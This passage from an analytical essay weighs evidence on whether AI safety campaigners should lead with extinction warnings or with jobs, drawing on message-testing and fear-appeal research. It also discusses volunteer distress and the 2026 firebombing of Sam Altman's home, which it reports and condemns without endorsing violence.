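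Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unreal. They also engage best with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

They then tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. On average each person saw a given message 15 × 4/18 = 3.3 times. In its simplest form, a message's score in such a test is

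(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling)/times shown

Jobs was the top-ranked theme. Children ranked close to the top and had the most consistent scores. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is good evidence that most Americans would rather hear about jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about mobilization. Participants had to rank messages against each other, and there was no control group, so we can't tell whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing, or neither. The study also didn't ask anyone to take an action, such as signing a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower the theme's average a lot, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

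People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a private response to the threat rather than a political one.

Average reactions can also be a poor guide for a movement that recruits very few of the people it reaches. Suppose that 100,000 people see a message about jobs, most of them like it, and five join. Another 100,000 see a message about extinction, most of them dislike it, and twenty join. The message about jobs would get the better average rating, but the message about extinction would recruit four times as many people. Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that people already in AI safety seem unusually able to hear about death and stay effective. They conclude that spreading the same message more widely won't work, but a larger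 audience would also include more of these unusual people.

Some of the psychology is also not settled enough to support the argument. The claim about death comes from terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic findings. Frightening messages often work. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, mostly of health campaigns, covered more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of those in the comparison groups. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. But a person can give up smoking alone, so these results may not apply to collective action.

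Another common objection to extinction warnings, that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, looks mistaken for ordinary readers. In three preregistered experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. Politicians and journalists, who have limited time, might react differently.

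Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of extinction warnings had produced no mass mobilization. Ten months later, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI in two weeks, while extinction was in the news. That is a serious counterexample but not a refutation, because people may have signed up for other reasons. Coxon had worked at both companies named in the post, so readers may have been moved by blame for the companies or trust in Coxon. AI agents had also been breaking into companies that summer, which made the risk very concrete.

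People alarmed by an extinction warning may also put their energy into another cause. That week, people who rarely talk about AI asked the technology writer Brian Merchant questions such as whether it would kill us all. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) writes that he doesn't think it will, but that the idea may help fuel a movement against big technology companies. AI safety campaigners who lead with jobs make the opposite bet, that people who join for that reason will stay for another. One director estimates that about half of the people who join PauseAI Australia already do so mainly for reasons other than extinction risk.

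### Distress, and the attack on Sam Altman's home

There is little good evidence on how much distress the warnings cause. Merchant's questioners sound anxious, and Wrenn's interviews with animal rights activists suggest that constant exposure to horror wears people down. Neither shows how common exhaustion is among AI safety researchers or campaigners, or whether people leave because they are frightened, tired or no longer convinced. Groups that want to keep their volunteers would benefit from asking them.

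The most serious event associated with fear of AI was an attack on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. At about 3:40 in the morning, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the metal gate, and security staff put out the fire, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) identifies the alleged targets as Altman and a security guard, and reports that gunfire hit the house a few days later.

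These accusations remain unproven. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details had emerged about the defendant's mental health.

Writings attributed to the man accused in the Molotov cocktail attack on the OpenAI CEO's home express fear that AI will end humanity. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to PauseAI, he had no role in the group but had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one was flagged as "ambiguous". The Decoder quotes a post from early December: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator responded by threatening to ban him if he called for violence, and PauseAI later removed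 him.

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, as saying that violence and intimidation have no place in the conversation about AI. Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would deter another attack.

Alarm without an outlet may breed violence. A desperate person who believes that everyone is about to die, that named people are responsible and that lawful protest is useless can persuade himself that almost anything is justified. Foster's reply to Bregman shows how easily an argument can move from protest to violence. It dismisses calls to a senator as passive, then turns to anti-fascists who took up arms in the Spanish Civil War. Critics of the movement also point to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which said that governments enforcing a ban should be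 willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was writing about states, but a desperate reader may ignore that distinction.

The claim about outlets has some historical support. Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied Italian protest between 1966 and 1973 and found that violence by small groups became more prominent as mass protest declined. If the same is true of AI protest, then large, lawful campaigns protect against violence, and discouraging them would be a mistake.

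Defenders of the warnings can answer that belief in the danger is too common to predict much about who will be violent. If 53 percent of American adults think AI is likely to destroy humanity, that is nearly 140 million people, and hardly any have attacked anyone. Defenders can add that people must be free to warn of a real danger, and that the argument against their warnings would also silence campaigners against nuclear weapons or climate change.

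The San Francisco case doesn't fit either side's argument well. The defendant had an outlet. If the allegations are true, he spent about two years on the server of a group that offered lawful activities and forbade violence, and it did not stop him. We don't know whether he ever went to a meeting or made a friend there. Thirty-four messages in two years is little contact, and a chat server's moderator can ban someone but is unlikely to notice that he is in trouble.
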